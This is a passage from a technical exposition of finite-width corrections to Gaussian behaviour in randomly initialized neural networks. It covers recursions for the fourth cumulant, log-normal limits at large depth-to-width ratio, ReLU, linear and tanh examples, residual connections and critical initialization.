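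The four-point vertex is this covariance with its factor of 1/n removed, $V_{(12)(34)}=n\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Sigma_{12},\Sigma_{34})$. For a single input, V is n times the variance of Σ, so a single neuron has fourth cumulant 3V/n.

The squares of two different neurons that receive the same input have covariance V/n, even though the neurons themselves are uncorrelated. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer, where V is 5K², the correlation between the squares of two outputs is about 5/(2·100), or 0.025. This dependence is weak for one pair, but a hidden layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and the next layer averages over all of them, so their combined effect is not negligible.

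### What a layer creates and what it passes on

For a single input, $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is $C_b$ plus the average of the n terms $C_W\,\sigma(z_j)^2$. The variance of an average has a part from each term alone and a part from pairs of terms. Multiplying by n gives

$$V^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\sigma(z_1)^2\big)+C_W^2\,(n-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\sigma(z_1)^2,\sigma(z_2)^2\big),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two neurons of layer ℓ.

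The variance term is the non-Gaussianity that the layer creates. It would be there even if layer ℓ were exactly Gaussian, so to leading order we can evaluate it with a Gaussian variable u of variance K.

The covariance term is the non-Gaussianity carried over from earlier layers. Given $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, the two neurons are independent, so their squared activations are correlated only through $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. Let $G(K)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2]$ be the mean squared activation at variance K. If $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ differs from K by a small amount ε, each neuron's mean squared activation changes by $G'(K)\,\varepsilon$. The covariance of the squared activations is therefore $G'(K)^2$ times the variance of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, or $G'(K)^2V^{(\ell)}/n$. The factor n−1 cancels the 1/n, so the weak dependence between pairs contributes at the same order in 1/n as the newly created term.

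Alongside the recursion for the Gaussian process kernel, written here for one input, these steps give the recursion for V:

$$K^{(\ell+1)}=C_b+C_W\,G\big(K^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad V^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\Big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^4]-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)^2]^2\Big)+\chi^2\,V^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi=C_W\,G'\big(K^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The number χ is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small change in the variance. V starts from $V^{(1)}=0$ because a first-layer preactivation is a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian.

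Yaida reached the same equations by repeated use of Wick's rule. His version replaces the derivative with an average,

$$G'(K)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)^2\,(u^2-K)\big]}{2K^2},$$

which follows from differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to K. This form is convenient for activations with kinks, since it contains no derivative of σ.

For ReLU, only positive values of u contribute, so each average is half its usual Gaussian value: $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=K/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4]=3K^2/2$. With $C_W=2$ and no biases, the created term is

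$$4\Big(\frac32-\frac14\Big)K^2=5K^2 .$$

Since G(K) = K/2, its slope is ½ and χ = 1. Each hidden layer carries over the previous V unchanged and adds 5K², so V is 5K² after one hidden layer and 10K² after two.

A linear network with $C_W=1$ has G(K) = K, so again χ = 1. The created term is 3K² − K² = 2K², so V is 4K² after two hidden layers. The fourth cumulant is then 12K²/n, which matches the twelve diagrams of order 1/n for four outputs of such a network.

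The activation σ(z) = z² behaves differently because it amplifies relative changes in variance. With $C_W=1/3$ the recursion for K is $K^{(\ell+1)}=(K^{(\ell)})^2$, so a variance that is 1% too large in one layer is about 2% too large in the next. The ratio V/K² carried over from the previous layer is therefore multiplied by 2² = 4. The table compares the three activations to first order in 1/n.

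| Activation | Created term in V/K² | Factor on inherited V/K² | V/K² after 1 and 2 hidden layers | Excess kurtosis at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 2, 4 | 0.06, 0.12 |
| ReLU | 5 | 1 | 5, 10 | 0.15, 0.30 |
| z² | 10.7 | 4 | 10.7, 53.3 | 0.32, 1.60 |

For ReLU with one input, we can also compute the step exactly. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Nica and Ortmann show that $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ therefore equals $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ times an average of n independent terms. The exact recursion is $V^{(\ell+1)}=5K^2+(1+5/n)V^{(\ell)}$. With n = 100 and two hidden layers, it gives 10.25K², compared with 10K² from the first-order recursion.

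Yaida compared the predicted output distributions with the outputs of a million random networks, using one handwritten digit as the input. In networks with two hidden layers of widths n and 2n, the prediction was accurate for n as small as about 10 with linear activations and about 30 with ReLU. With the activation z², it was accurate down to n of about 30 with one hidden layer but only down to about 100 with two, as expected from the large entries in the last row of the table.

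To check V for another network, a reader can compute Σ in each sampled network from the activations of the last hidden layer and multiply the variance of Σ across samples by n. The relative error of a variance estimate from N samples is about $\sqrt{2/N}$, so roughly 200 networks give V to within 10%. Estimating V from the fourth moment of the outputs takes far more networks, because the standard error of the excess kurtosis of N nearly Gaussian samples is about $\sqrt{24/N}$. Measuring an excess kurtosis of 0.15 to within 10% takes about 100,000 networks.

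### The shift in the mean covariance

The randomness of Σ also moves the average covariance slightly away from K. For one input, write the mean of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ as $K^{(\ell)}+S^{(\ell)}/n$. Yaida calls S the self-energy, a name from particle physics. The mean of $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is $C_b+C_W\,\mathbb{E}[G(\Sigma^{(\ell)})]$, and expanding G to second order around K gives

$$S^{(\ell+1)}=\chi\,S^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12\,C_W\,G''\big(K^{(\ell)}\big)\,V^{(\ell)},\qquad S^{(1)}=0 .$$

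The last term appears because the average of a curved function differs from the function's value at the average. Since $V^{(1)}=0$, the shift is also zero after one hidden layer and can first appear after two.

For linear and ReLU networks, G is a straight line, so S is zero in every layer for a single input. For σ(z) = z² with $C_W=1/3$, the mean variance after two hidden layers exceeds its infinite-width value by a factor of 1 + 10.7/n, or about 11% at n = 100. The sign of the correction depends on the curvature of G. For tanh at small K, G(K) is approximately K − 2K², which curves downward, so finite width lowers the mean variance.

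For ReLU, finite width does shift the mean covariance between two different inputs, because that covariance is a curved function of the three entries of Σ it depends on. For the two inputs at right angles, whose correlation at infinite width is 0.494 after two hidden layers, expanding in all three entries gives a mean covariance of (0.494 − 0.29/n)K. At n = 100, this is only about 0.6% below the infinite-width value.

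Roberts and Yaida treat this shift as less important than V, even though both are of order 1/n. S slightly changes a covariance already present at infinite width, while V gives the leading value of quantities that would otherwise be zero, such as the covariance between functions of two different neurons.

### Several inputs

With several inputs, the same two terms appear with more indices. Let $u_a$ be jointly Gaussian variables with covariances $K^{(\ell)}_{ab}$, and write $\sigma_a$ for $\sigma(u_a)$. When all hidden layers have width n, Yaida's formula is

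$$\begin{aligned}V^{(\ell+1)}_{(12)(34)}={}&C_W^2\Big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_3\sigma_4]-\mathbb{E}[\sigma_1\sigma_2]\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_3\sigma_4]\Big)\\&+\frac{C_W^2}{4}\sum_{a,b,c,d}\widehat V^{(ab)(cd)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_1\sigma_2(u_au_b-K_{ab})\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_3\sigma_4(u_cu_d-K_{cd})\big].\end{aligned}$$

The hat on V means that each of its four indices has been multiplied by the inverse of the kernel matrix:

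$$\widehat V^{(ab)(cd)}=\sum_{a',b',c',d'}(K^{-1})_{aa'}(K^{-1})_{bb'}(K^{-1})_{cc'}(K^{-1})_{dd'}\,V^{(\ell)}_{(a'b')(c'd')} .$$

The created term contains an average over up to four correlated Gaussian variables, so in general it is a four-dimensional integral. If σ is a polynomial, Wick's rule gives all the averages in closed form. For most other activations, one has to integrate numerically. Nica and Ortmann simplify the ReLU integrals by separating the length of the vector of u's from its direction. The integral over the length can be done by hand, leaving an integral over angles.

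The inherited term is easier than it looks. Gaussian integration by parts, which Nica and Ortmann use, turns each inverse kernel and its factor of u into a derivative. The term becomes

$$\frac{C_W^2}{4}\sum_{a,b,c,d}V^{(\ell)}_{(ab)(cd)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_a\partial_b(\sigma_1\sigma_2)\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_c\partial_d(\sigma_3\sigma_4)\big],$$

where $\partial_a$ is the derivative with respect to $u_a$. The product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ depends only on $u_1$ and $u_2$, so a and b need to run over just those two inputs, and c and d over inputs 3 and 4. There are at most 16 terms, however large the dataset, and each average is at most two-dimensional. Storage is still a problem. A set of 128 inputs has 8,256 pairs, and V has one entry for every pair of pairs, about 34 million in all after allowing for symmetry.

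In a ReLU network with two orthogonal inputs of equal length, $V_{(11)(22)}$ is zero after one hidden layer because the first-layer preactivations for the two inputs are independent. The entry $V_{(12)(12)}$, which measures how much the covariance between the two inputs varies from network to network, is (1 − 1/π²)K², or about 0.90K². In the next layer, the preactivations for the two inputs have correlation 0.32, so the created part of $V_{(11)(22)}$ is 1.03K². The inherited part is still zero.

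So after two hidden layers, one output at $x_1$ and a different output at $x_2$ are no longer independent. At n = 100 the covariance of their squares is about 0.010K², compared with 0.10K² when both outputs receive the same input. Nica and Ortmann saw this dependence for orthogonal inputs in simulations of ReLU networks of width 64.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

Nearly identical inputs make K nearly singular, and the inverse kernels then magnify small numerical errors. If two inputs have unit variance and correlation 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue of K is 0.01, and four inverses can multiply an error in V by as much as 10⁸. In ReLU networks, this gets worse with depth because the correlations between inputs rise towards 1. In a ReLU network without biases, K is exactly singular when one input is a positive multiple of another, such as the same image at two brightness levels.

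The form with derivatives avoids the inverses and is safer to program. For ReLU it needs some care at the kink, where the second derivative is a Dirac delta. The averages in the recursion for V stay finite, but the formula for the shift S contains terms proportional to 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the inputs. When θ is small, these terms are large and nearly cancel.

Hidden layers of unequal width are another source of mistakes. Yaida defines V in layer ℓ+1 by taking out the factor $1/n_\ell$, where $n_\ell$ is the width of the layer below. The inherited term then needs an extra factor $n_\ell/n_{\ell-1}$. It is simpler to follow V divided by the width, which is just the variance of Σ. For ReLU with hidden widths 100 and 200, this gives

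$$\frac{5K^2}{100}+\frac{5K^2}{200}=0.075K^2 .$$

Leaving out the ratio of widths would give 0.05K². In the first step, the ratio contains the number of input components, which need not be large, but the ratio has no effect because it multiplies $V^{(1)}=0$.

The number of outputs m must also stay small compared with n if one wants their joint distribution. Each output of a very wide output layer is still nearly Gaussian, but the average of the squares of all m outputs estimates Σ with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/m}$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Σ itself varies between networks by a relative amount $\sqrt{5/n}$. For m = n = 100 these are 14% and 22%, so the variation in Σ is clearly detectable from a single network's outputs. Yaida notes that when m is not small compared with n, one would have to sum an infinite series instead of keeping only the first correction.

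Hidden layers also have width n, but they don't cause this difficulty for the recursion because the variance and covariance of squared activations in one layer involve at most two neurons at a time. The joint distribution of any fixed number of neurons is close to Gaussian when n is large.

### Layers as scales

Yaida compares the recursions to renormalization-group flow, a method from physics for relating descriptions of a system at different scales. Physicists average over the finest details, such as the motion of individual atoms, to describe larger regions, and then repeat the step. Each step changes the strengths of the interactions in the description. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) gives the standard definitions, by which an interaction is relevant if it grows under this repeated averaging and irrelevant if it shrinks.

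In a neural network, averaging over the preactivations of layer ℓ gives the distribution of those in layer ℓ+1. Roberts and Yaida call this process representation group flow, by analogy with renormalization group (RG) flow in physics. Depth corresponds to scale, and K, V and S correspond to the interaction strengths, which physicists call running couplings. In RG terms, the departure from a Gaussian in the ReLU example is relevant, because V grows by 5K² in each layer while K stays the same.

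The analogy suggests useful questions, such as whether V/K² grows with depth, settles at a fixed value or decays to zero, and whether different activation functions lead to the same behavior. The coefficients, however, come entirely from Gaussian averages. In physics, the variables that remain after averaging usually give a coarser picture of the original ones, whereas the next layer of a random network consists of new neurons with fresh random weights. The network also has not yet been trained on any data that could distinguish important features from unimportant ones. Yaida presents the idea that networks discard irrelevant details and extract relevant features as an "audacious hypothesis" for future work.

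### Higher cumulants and the rigorous theory

The recursions for K, V and S are complete to order 1/n only if cumulants above the fourth are smaller than 1/n. Yaida proved by induction that they are. These higher cumulants vanish in the first layer, and if they are at most of order 1/n² in one layer, the same holds in the next. The only restriction on the activation function is that the Gaussian averages exist, and they might not exist if the function grows exponentially.

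Hanin proved a sharper result in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. At fixed depth, the cumulant of 2k preactivations is of order $n^{1-k}$, and cumulants of odd order are zero when biases and weights are Gaussian with mean zero. Connected diagrams give the same powers in linear networks. The theorem also covers derivatives of the preactivations with respect to the input.

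The power comes from the random covariance Σ. A cumulant of 2k preactivations is a sum of k-th cumulants of Σ, and Σ is an average over n neurons. If the neurons were independent, the k-th cumulant of this average would be of order $n^{1-k}$. They are dependent, and as in Hanin's proof of the Gaussian limit, most of the proof deals with that dependence, here showing that it is too weak to change the power.

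Hanin requires some derivative of σ to exist almost everywhere and to grow no faster than a polynomial. He also requires either that σ be smooth or that the infinite-width covariance matrix K have no zero eigenvalue in any layer. ReLU is not smooth, so the theorem applies to ReLU networks only when the inputs are distinct enough that K has no zero eigenvalue. The theorem's constants depend on the depth, so a small power of 1/n does not guarantee a small cumulant in a deep network.

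The theorem also makes the recursions close, because to leading order the cumulant of order 2k in one layer depends only on cumulants of order 2k or lower in the layer before. One can therefore compute V without the sixth cumulant, and the sixth without the eighth. Hanin gives explicit recursions for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants with a single input. (His κ₄ is V/n, a third of the fourth cumulant of one preactivation.) Nica and Ortmann proved the recursion for V with several inputs, under the same assumption on σ and with a non-singular kernel. They use the actual mean covariance instead of Yaida's K in the Gaussian averages, which therefore already include the shift S.

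The ReLU example shows how lower cumulants feed into higher ones. The sixth cumulant of an output is 15 times the third cumulant of Σ. After one hidden layer the third cumulant of Σ is 44K³/n², all of it newly created. After two it is

$$\big(44+150+44\big)\frac{K^3}{n^2}=\frac{238K^3}{n^2}.$$

Here the second layer adds 44, and another 44 carries over from the sixth cumulant of the first layer. The remaining 150 comes from the first layer's fourth cumulant, because a network with a larger than usual variance in the first layer also has larger fluctuations in the second.

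At n = 100, after two hidden layers, the sixth cumulant is about 0.36K³ and the fourth is 0.30K². The sixth cumulant has much less effect on the moments, even though its coefficient is no smaller. For a Gaussian, the sixth moment of the output is 15K³. The fourth cumulant adds 15K × 0.30K² = 4.5K³ to this, and the sixth cumulant adds only 0.36K³.

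## How the departure grows with depth

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network adds 5K² to the V it receives, so the departure from a Gaussian grows with depth. The recursion is easiest to solve at critical initialization, where the weight and bias variances keep signals and gradients from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth at infinite width. Without biases, this means $C_W=2$ for ReLU and $C_W=1$ for linear and tanh networks.

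### Adding up the layers

In critical linear and ReLU networks, K is the same in every layer and χ = 1. The variance of Σ at the output, which is V/n when all widths are equal, is therefore a sum with one term per hidden layer. For one input and hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, Yaida found

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Sigma)=2K^2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\ \ \text{(linear)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Sigma)=5K^2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell}\ \ \text{(ReLU)}.$$

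Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $a$ instead of setting them to zero, has a coefficient between those of linear and ReLU networks. The coefficient is $6(1+a^4)/(1+a^2)^2-1$, which is 4.9 for $a=0.1$.

When the widths all equal n, the sum is L/n, the depth-to-width ratio. To first order, the excess kurtosis of an output is 6L/n for a linear network and 15L/n for a ReLU network.

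A single narrow layer can dominate the sum. Ten hidden layers of width 100 give a sum of 0.10. Reducing one layer to width 10 raises the sum to 0.19, the same as for nineteen layers of width 100. The narrow layer's position doesn't matter, and widening the other nine can't bring the sum below 0.10. For a fixed total number of hidden neurons, the sum is smallest when all layers have the same width. Yaida notes that Hanin and Rolnick had already encountered this sum in 2018 and proposed minimizing it as a guide to choosing an architecture.

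### Exact results for one input

For a single input, the exact one-layer recursion for ReLU extends to any depth. Each hidden layer multiplies Σ by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n, so Σ at the output is K times a product of L such factors. The second moment of a product of independent factors is the product of their second moments, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma^2]=K^2\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L},\qquad \text{excess kurtosis}=3\Big[\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L}-1\Big].$$

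For a linear network, the 5 becomes a 2. If the layers have different widths, the power becomes a product of factors $1+5/n_\ell$. The table compares the exact excess kurtosis with the first-order value at n = 100.

| Hidden layers L | L/n | ReLU, first order | ReLU, exact | Linear, first order | Linear, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
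| 20 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 4.96 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 15 | about 390 | 6 | 18.7 |

At this width, the first-order value stays within 10% of the exact value for up to five hidden layers with ReLU and up to eleven in a linear network. Nica and Ortmann saw the same pattern in simulations of ReLU networks of width 64 with up to 32 layers. At that width and 32 layers, the exact variance of Σ is 10.1K², four times the first-order value of 2.5K².

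Expanding the exact formula in powers of 1/n shows why the first-order result fails:

$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L}-1=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\binom{L}{k}\frac{5^k}{n^k}\approx\frac{5L}{n}+\frac12\Big(\frac{5L}{n}\Big)^2+\frac16\Big(\frac{5L}{n}\Big)^3+\cdots$$

The term of order $1/n^k$ comes from products of fluctuations in k different layers. There are about $L^k/k!$ ways to choose those layers, which offsets the small factor $1/n^k$. At L = n = 100, the first five terms are 5, 12.4, 20.2, 24.5 and 23.5, so the fourth-order term is the largest. Widening the network doesn't help if its depth grows in proportion, because the terms depend almost entirely on L/n. Adding the second-order correction extends the usable range a little, but no fixed number of corrections is enough once 5L/n is well above 1.

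### The log-normal regime

An output is Gaussian once Σ is given, so for one input it is enough to know the distribution of Σ. Since Σ/K is a product of L independent factors, its logarithm is a sum of L independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies to that sum. A factor with mean 1 and small variance 5/n has a logarithm with mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n. Adding up the layers gives

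$$\log\frac{\Sigma}{K}\;\approx\;\mathcal N\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2},\,\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=5\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell}.$$

The random variance is thus approximately log-normal, and the output is $\sqrt{\Sigma}$ times an independent standard Gaussian. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this with an error that vanishes as the sum of $1/n_\ell^2$ goes to zero. In the linear case, the 5 in β becomes a 2. Their result allows any weight distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives no single value positive probability. Apart from its variance, only its fourth moment affects β, and only through the first layer.

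For the ReLU example with L = n = 100, β is 5. The mean of Σ is still exactly K, but the median is about 8% of K, because a few networks with very large outputs raise the mean. About 13% of random networks have a Σ above the mean. A change of one standard deviation in log Σ multiplies or divides Σ by about 9. With 20 layers at the same width, β is 1, the median is about 60% of K, and one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7.

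These rare networks make V very hard to measure by sampling. At L = n = 100, estimating V to within 10% would take around ten billion samples of Σ, compared with about 200 near the Gaussian limit. Estimating the variance of log Σ to the same accuracy still takes only about 200 samples, so in a deep network it is better to measure that variance and compare it with β.

Hanin and Nica obtain the moments of Σ by counting paths through the network. The k-th moment involves k paths, and in any given layer two of them meet at the same neuron with probability about k(k−1)/(2n). In a linear network a meeting multiplies the contribution by 3, because the path segments that meet there can pair up in three ways instead of one. In a ReLU network it multiplies it by 6, because the two paths now need only one active neuron instead of two, and each neuron is active with probability ½. Each layer therefore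 multiplies the moment by

$$1+(6-1)\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2n},$$

and L layers give approximately $e^{\beta k(k-1)/2}$, as for a log-normal variable. For k = 2 the factor for one layer is 1 + 5/n, in agreement with the exact formula. The theorem covers moments for which k(k−1)/2 is less than the smallest width, so k can be at most 14 at width 100.

The log-normal law appears only when depth and width grow together. If n goes to infinity first, Σ equals K and the output is Gaussian. If L goes to infinity at fixed n, Σ goes to zero in almost every network, because the logarithm of the factor contributed by each layer has a negative mean.

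In very narrow ReLU networks the approximation also breaks down because all n neurons of a layer can be inactive at once, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. Without biases, the network's output is then exactly zero. This probability is negligible at n = 100, but a network with 20 hidden layers of width 5 has zero output 47% of the time.

### Several inputs

For linear networks, Nica and Ortmann also solved the recursion exactly with several inputs. Their solution is

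$$V_{(12)(34)}=v_L\big(K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}\big)+w_L\,K_{12}K_{34},$$

with

$$v_L=\frac n3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L}-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{L}\Big],\qquad w_L=\frac n3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{L}+2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{L}-3\Big].$$

The first-order recursion gives $v_L=L$ and $w_L=0$, so it misses the pairing $K_{12}K_{34}$ entirely. For small L/n the missing coefficient is about L(L−1)/n.

This matters most for two orthogonal inputs, for which $K_{12}=0$. To first order, the output variances $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ for the two inputs are uncorrelated. But in any particular network, random weights give the hidden representations of the two inputs some overlap. In the next layer, this overlap makes the sizes of the two representations fluctuate together. The resulting correlation is a second-order effect because one layer creates the overlap and another acts on it.

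At n = L = 32, the exact coefficients are v = 70 and w = 50, whereas the first-order calculation gives v = 32 and w = 0. The covariance of $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ is $wK_{11}K_{22}/n$, or about $1.6K_{11}K_{22}$. Simulations of 65,536 networks agree with the exact solution.

No exact formula is known for ReLU networks with different inputs, but in the simulations the first-order recursion underestimates the cumulants in this case too. Earlier work that Nica and Ortmann cite describes the angle between two inputs in this regime as a random process across layers, again governed by L/n.

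Correlations between inputs also complicate a joint limit of large depth and width. In ReLU networks at infinite width, the correlation between two inputs of equal norm approaches 1 as the depth $L$ grows, with a gap that shrinks as $1/L^2$, so any fixed set of such inputs becomes indistinguishable. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin suggests rescaling the distances between inputs to keep the limit informative, but leaves this for future work.

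### Activations like tanh

The departure grows more slowly in tanh networks. At critical initialization, K falls by about 2K² per layer once it is small, so after many layers K is about 1/(2ℓ), whatever the length of the input. The slope χ is about 1 − 4K, or 1 − 2/ℓ. The newly created term is about 2K², as in a linear network, because tanh is nearly linear close to zero. Putting these into the recursion for V gives

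$$V^{(\ell+1)}\approx\frac{1}{2\ell^2}+\Big(1-\frac4\ell\Big)V^{(\ell)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V^{(\ell)}\approx\frac{1}{6\ell},\qquad \frac{V}{nK^2}\approx\frac23\,\frac Ln .$$

For tanh networks, the excess kurtosis is about 2L/n. The coefficient is a third of the one for linear networks because tanh flattens large signals. A network whose variance is above average at one layer loses more of it at the next, so the variances of different networks move closer together. At width n = 100 and depth L = 20, the excess kurtosis is about 0.40, compared with a first-order value of 3.00 for ReLU.

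Roberts and Yaida find the same coefficient, 2/3, for a class of activations that resemble tanh near zero. Hanin proves it for smooth odd functions whose linear and cubic coefficients at zero have opposite signs, provided K decays with depth as just described. The relative error of the 2/3 coefficient is of order 1/L, so it can be inaccurate for shallow networks.

He also proves that to leading order the sixth and eighth cumulants, divided by K³ and K⁴, grow as (L/n)² and (L/n)³. He conjectures that this pattern holds at every order and for every critically initialized activation, and that a limiting distribution exists for each value of L/n. The log-normal law gives that distribution for ReLU and similar activations, but nobody has yet identified it for tanh.

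### Exploding and vanishing gradients

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an early weight contains a product of random matrices, one for each later layer. In a deep network this product can be so large that a training step is unstable, or so small that the weight barely moves. This is the exploding and vanishing gradient problem. For ReLU, Hanin and Nica show that the squared rate at which the final layer changes when the input moves in a fixed direction follows the same approximately log-normal law as Σ, with the same β. At L = n = 100, this squared rate typically varies between networks by a factor of about 9 either way.

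Hanin proves a related result for tanh-like activations at critical initialization. In each random network, take the squared derivatives of one output with respect to all the first-layer weights, and call their mean M and their variance across weights S. Averaging over networks gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E[S]}{\mathbb E[M]^2}=C\Big(1+\frac83\,\frac Ln+\cdots\Big),$$

where C is a positive constant that depends on the input and the activation. Hanin's formulation of the problem is that one learning rate cannot suit all the weights in a group if their squared gradients vary too much. In this sense, to leading order in 1/n, first-layer weights suffer from the problem if and only if L/n is large.

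The theorem is weakest where L/n is large, because the constant in its error term of order 1/n² may depend on L. Up to known factors for the input and activation, C is the ratio a single network would have if its first-layer gradients were independent Gaussians with a common scale. The factor 1 + 8L/(3n) matches the variation of that scale across networks. So the growth with L/n seems to come mostly from some networks having larger gradients overall, and less from increasing inequality among the weights of one network. If so, setting the first-layer learning rate separately for each network would remove much of the problem for those weights.

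### An estimate of the best ratio

Depth also makes neurons in the same layer more dependent on one another, and Roberts and Yaida use this to estimate a best depth-to-width ratio. They measure the dependence by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one group of neurons reduces the uncertainty about another. For a single input and two groups of $m_1$ and $m_2$ neurons in the last layer of a random network, they find

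$$I=\frac{m_1m_2}{8}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{n}\Big)^2-\frac{m_1m_2(20+3m_1+3m_2)}{48}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{n}\Big)^3+\cdots,$$

where ν is 2/3 for tanh, 2 for linear networks and 5 for ReLU. The first term grows with depth and the second eventually outweighs it. Splitting a layer of m neurons into two equal halves puts the maximum at

$$\frac Ln=\frac{4}{\nu\,(20+3m)} .$$

With ten outputs, the best depth-to-width ratio is 0.12 for tanh and 0.016 for ReLU. At n = 100, that is about twelve hidden layers for tanh and two for ReLU. Roberts and Yaida interpret this ratio as the boundary between networks that their theory describes and networks too deep to train.

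The estimate assumes that more mutual information before training is better. This assumption is motivated by a principle from unsupervised learning that representations should retain as much information as possible, but no networks were trained to test it. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of outputs. With 100 outputs, the estimated optimal depth of a ReLU network of width 100 is a quarter of a hidden layer.

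Cutting off the series is a more serious problem. At the maximum, the second term is two-thirds as large as the first, so the omitted terms may well matter. For ReLU, the log-normal law shows that they do at larger L/n. The logarithm of an output's magnitude is the sum of ½ log Σ, which all outputs share, and a term independent for each output. The shared part has variance 5L/(4n), while the variance of the independent part stays at about 1.2. As L/n grows, the shared part dominates, and the size of one output predicts the size of another more accurately. Mutual information therefore increases without limit, so any peak at small L/n must be local. The calculation is better evidence that neurons become dependent at a rate set by νL/n than that a particular depth is best.

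### Residual connections

Modern deep networks usually have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) studies ReLU networks with these connections (ResNets) as depth and width go to infinity at a fixed ratio L/n. The output distribution at initialization is again log-normal, with parameters that depend on L/n, so residual connections do not remove this dependence. In simulations, the log-normal limit described basic properties of standard ResNets very well, while the Gaussian limit described them poorly.

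They can change how much each layer contributes, as a linear example shows. Suppose each layer computes $z^{(\ell+1)}=z^{(\ell)}+\alpha Wz^{(\ell)}$, where the entries of W have variance 1/n. The mean squared preactivation then grows by a factor of 1 + α² per layer, and each layer adds

$$\frac2n\Big[1-\frac{1}{(1+\alpha^2)^2}\Big]$$

to the relative variance of Σ, instead of 2/n. With α = 1 this is 1.5/n, so twenty residual layers count as fifteen ordinary ones. With α² = 1/L, all the residual layers together add less than 4/n, however deep the network is.

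ReLU complicates the count because the carried-over signal makes each layer's pattern of active neurons resemble the next layer's, so the layers no longer contribute independently. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* also finds that fewer than half of the ReLUs in such a network are active at initialization. It proposes Balanced ResNets, a modified architecture that removes both effects and is easier to analyse.

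## Choosing the initial weight variance at finite width

The growth laws for V assume critical initialization, with weight variances taken from the infinite-width theory. At width 100, the weight variance that keeps signals steady could be slightly different. Papers since 2021 disagree about whether it is, largely because some average over many random networks while others follow one network at a time.

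### The growth factor for small distances

Take two nearly identical inputs, and let $\delta_j$ be the difference between their preactivations at neuron j. Write D for the average of $\delta_j^2$ over a layer. The difference between the two activations is approximately $\sigma'(z_j)\,\delta_j$, and the bias cancels because both inputs receive the same one. At infinite width, each layer therefore multiplies D by a fixed factor:

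$$D^{(\ell+1)}=\chi_\perp D^{(\ell)},\qquad \chi_\perp=C_W\,P(K),\qquad P(K)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(u)^2\big],$$

where u is Gaussian with variance K. Over 100 layers, a factor of 1.1 multiplies D by about 14,000, and a factor of 0.9 divides it by about 38,000. Squared gradients change by the same factor per layer on the way back. When $\chi_\perp$ is below 1, a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input, and its gradients vanish. When $\chi_\perp$ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart and gradients explode. Many papers call the boundary between the two regimes the edge of chaos.

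The recursion for V contains a different factor, $\chi=C_W\,G'(K)$, which multiplies a small change in the variance of a single input. For a smooth activation, $\chi=\chi_\perp+C_W\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma''(u)]$. The two factors are equal for linear and ReLU networks. For tanh, σ and σ″ have opposite signs, so χ is smaller than $\chi_\perp$ whenever K is positive.

In a linear network, $\chi_\perp=C_W$. In a ReLU network, $\chi_\perp=C_W/2$, because the slope is 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest. When $\chi_\perp=1$, any nonzero bias variance makes $K$ grow with every layer, so the only critical setting is $C_W=1$ for the linear network and $C_W=2$ for ReLU, both with zero bias variance.

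For tanh there is a whole line of critical settings, because a bias can make up for the signal that tanh flattens. If K settles at the value K*, the setting is

$$C_W=\frac{1}{P(K^*)},\qquad C_b=K^*-\frac{G(K^*)}{P(K^*)} .$$

The line starts at $C_W=1$ and $C_b=0$, where K* is zero. It passes through $C_W=1.24$, $C_b=0.002$ (K* = 0.14) and $C_W=1.76$, $C_b=0.05$ (K* = 0.57). A larger K* makes the network more nonlinear.

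### One condition for all the cumulants

The higher cumulants should not grow exponentially either, since a steady average is of little use if individual networks differ greatly from it. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* uses diagrams to show that one condition is enough to meet all these requirements, which matters because there are only two variances to adjust.

In these diagrams, each outer line stands for a preactivation in layer ℓ+1. The outer lines come in pairs, because Wick's rule applies once layer ℓ is fixed. Each pair ends on a fluctuation in the layer below,

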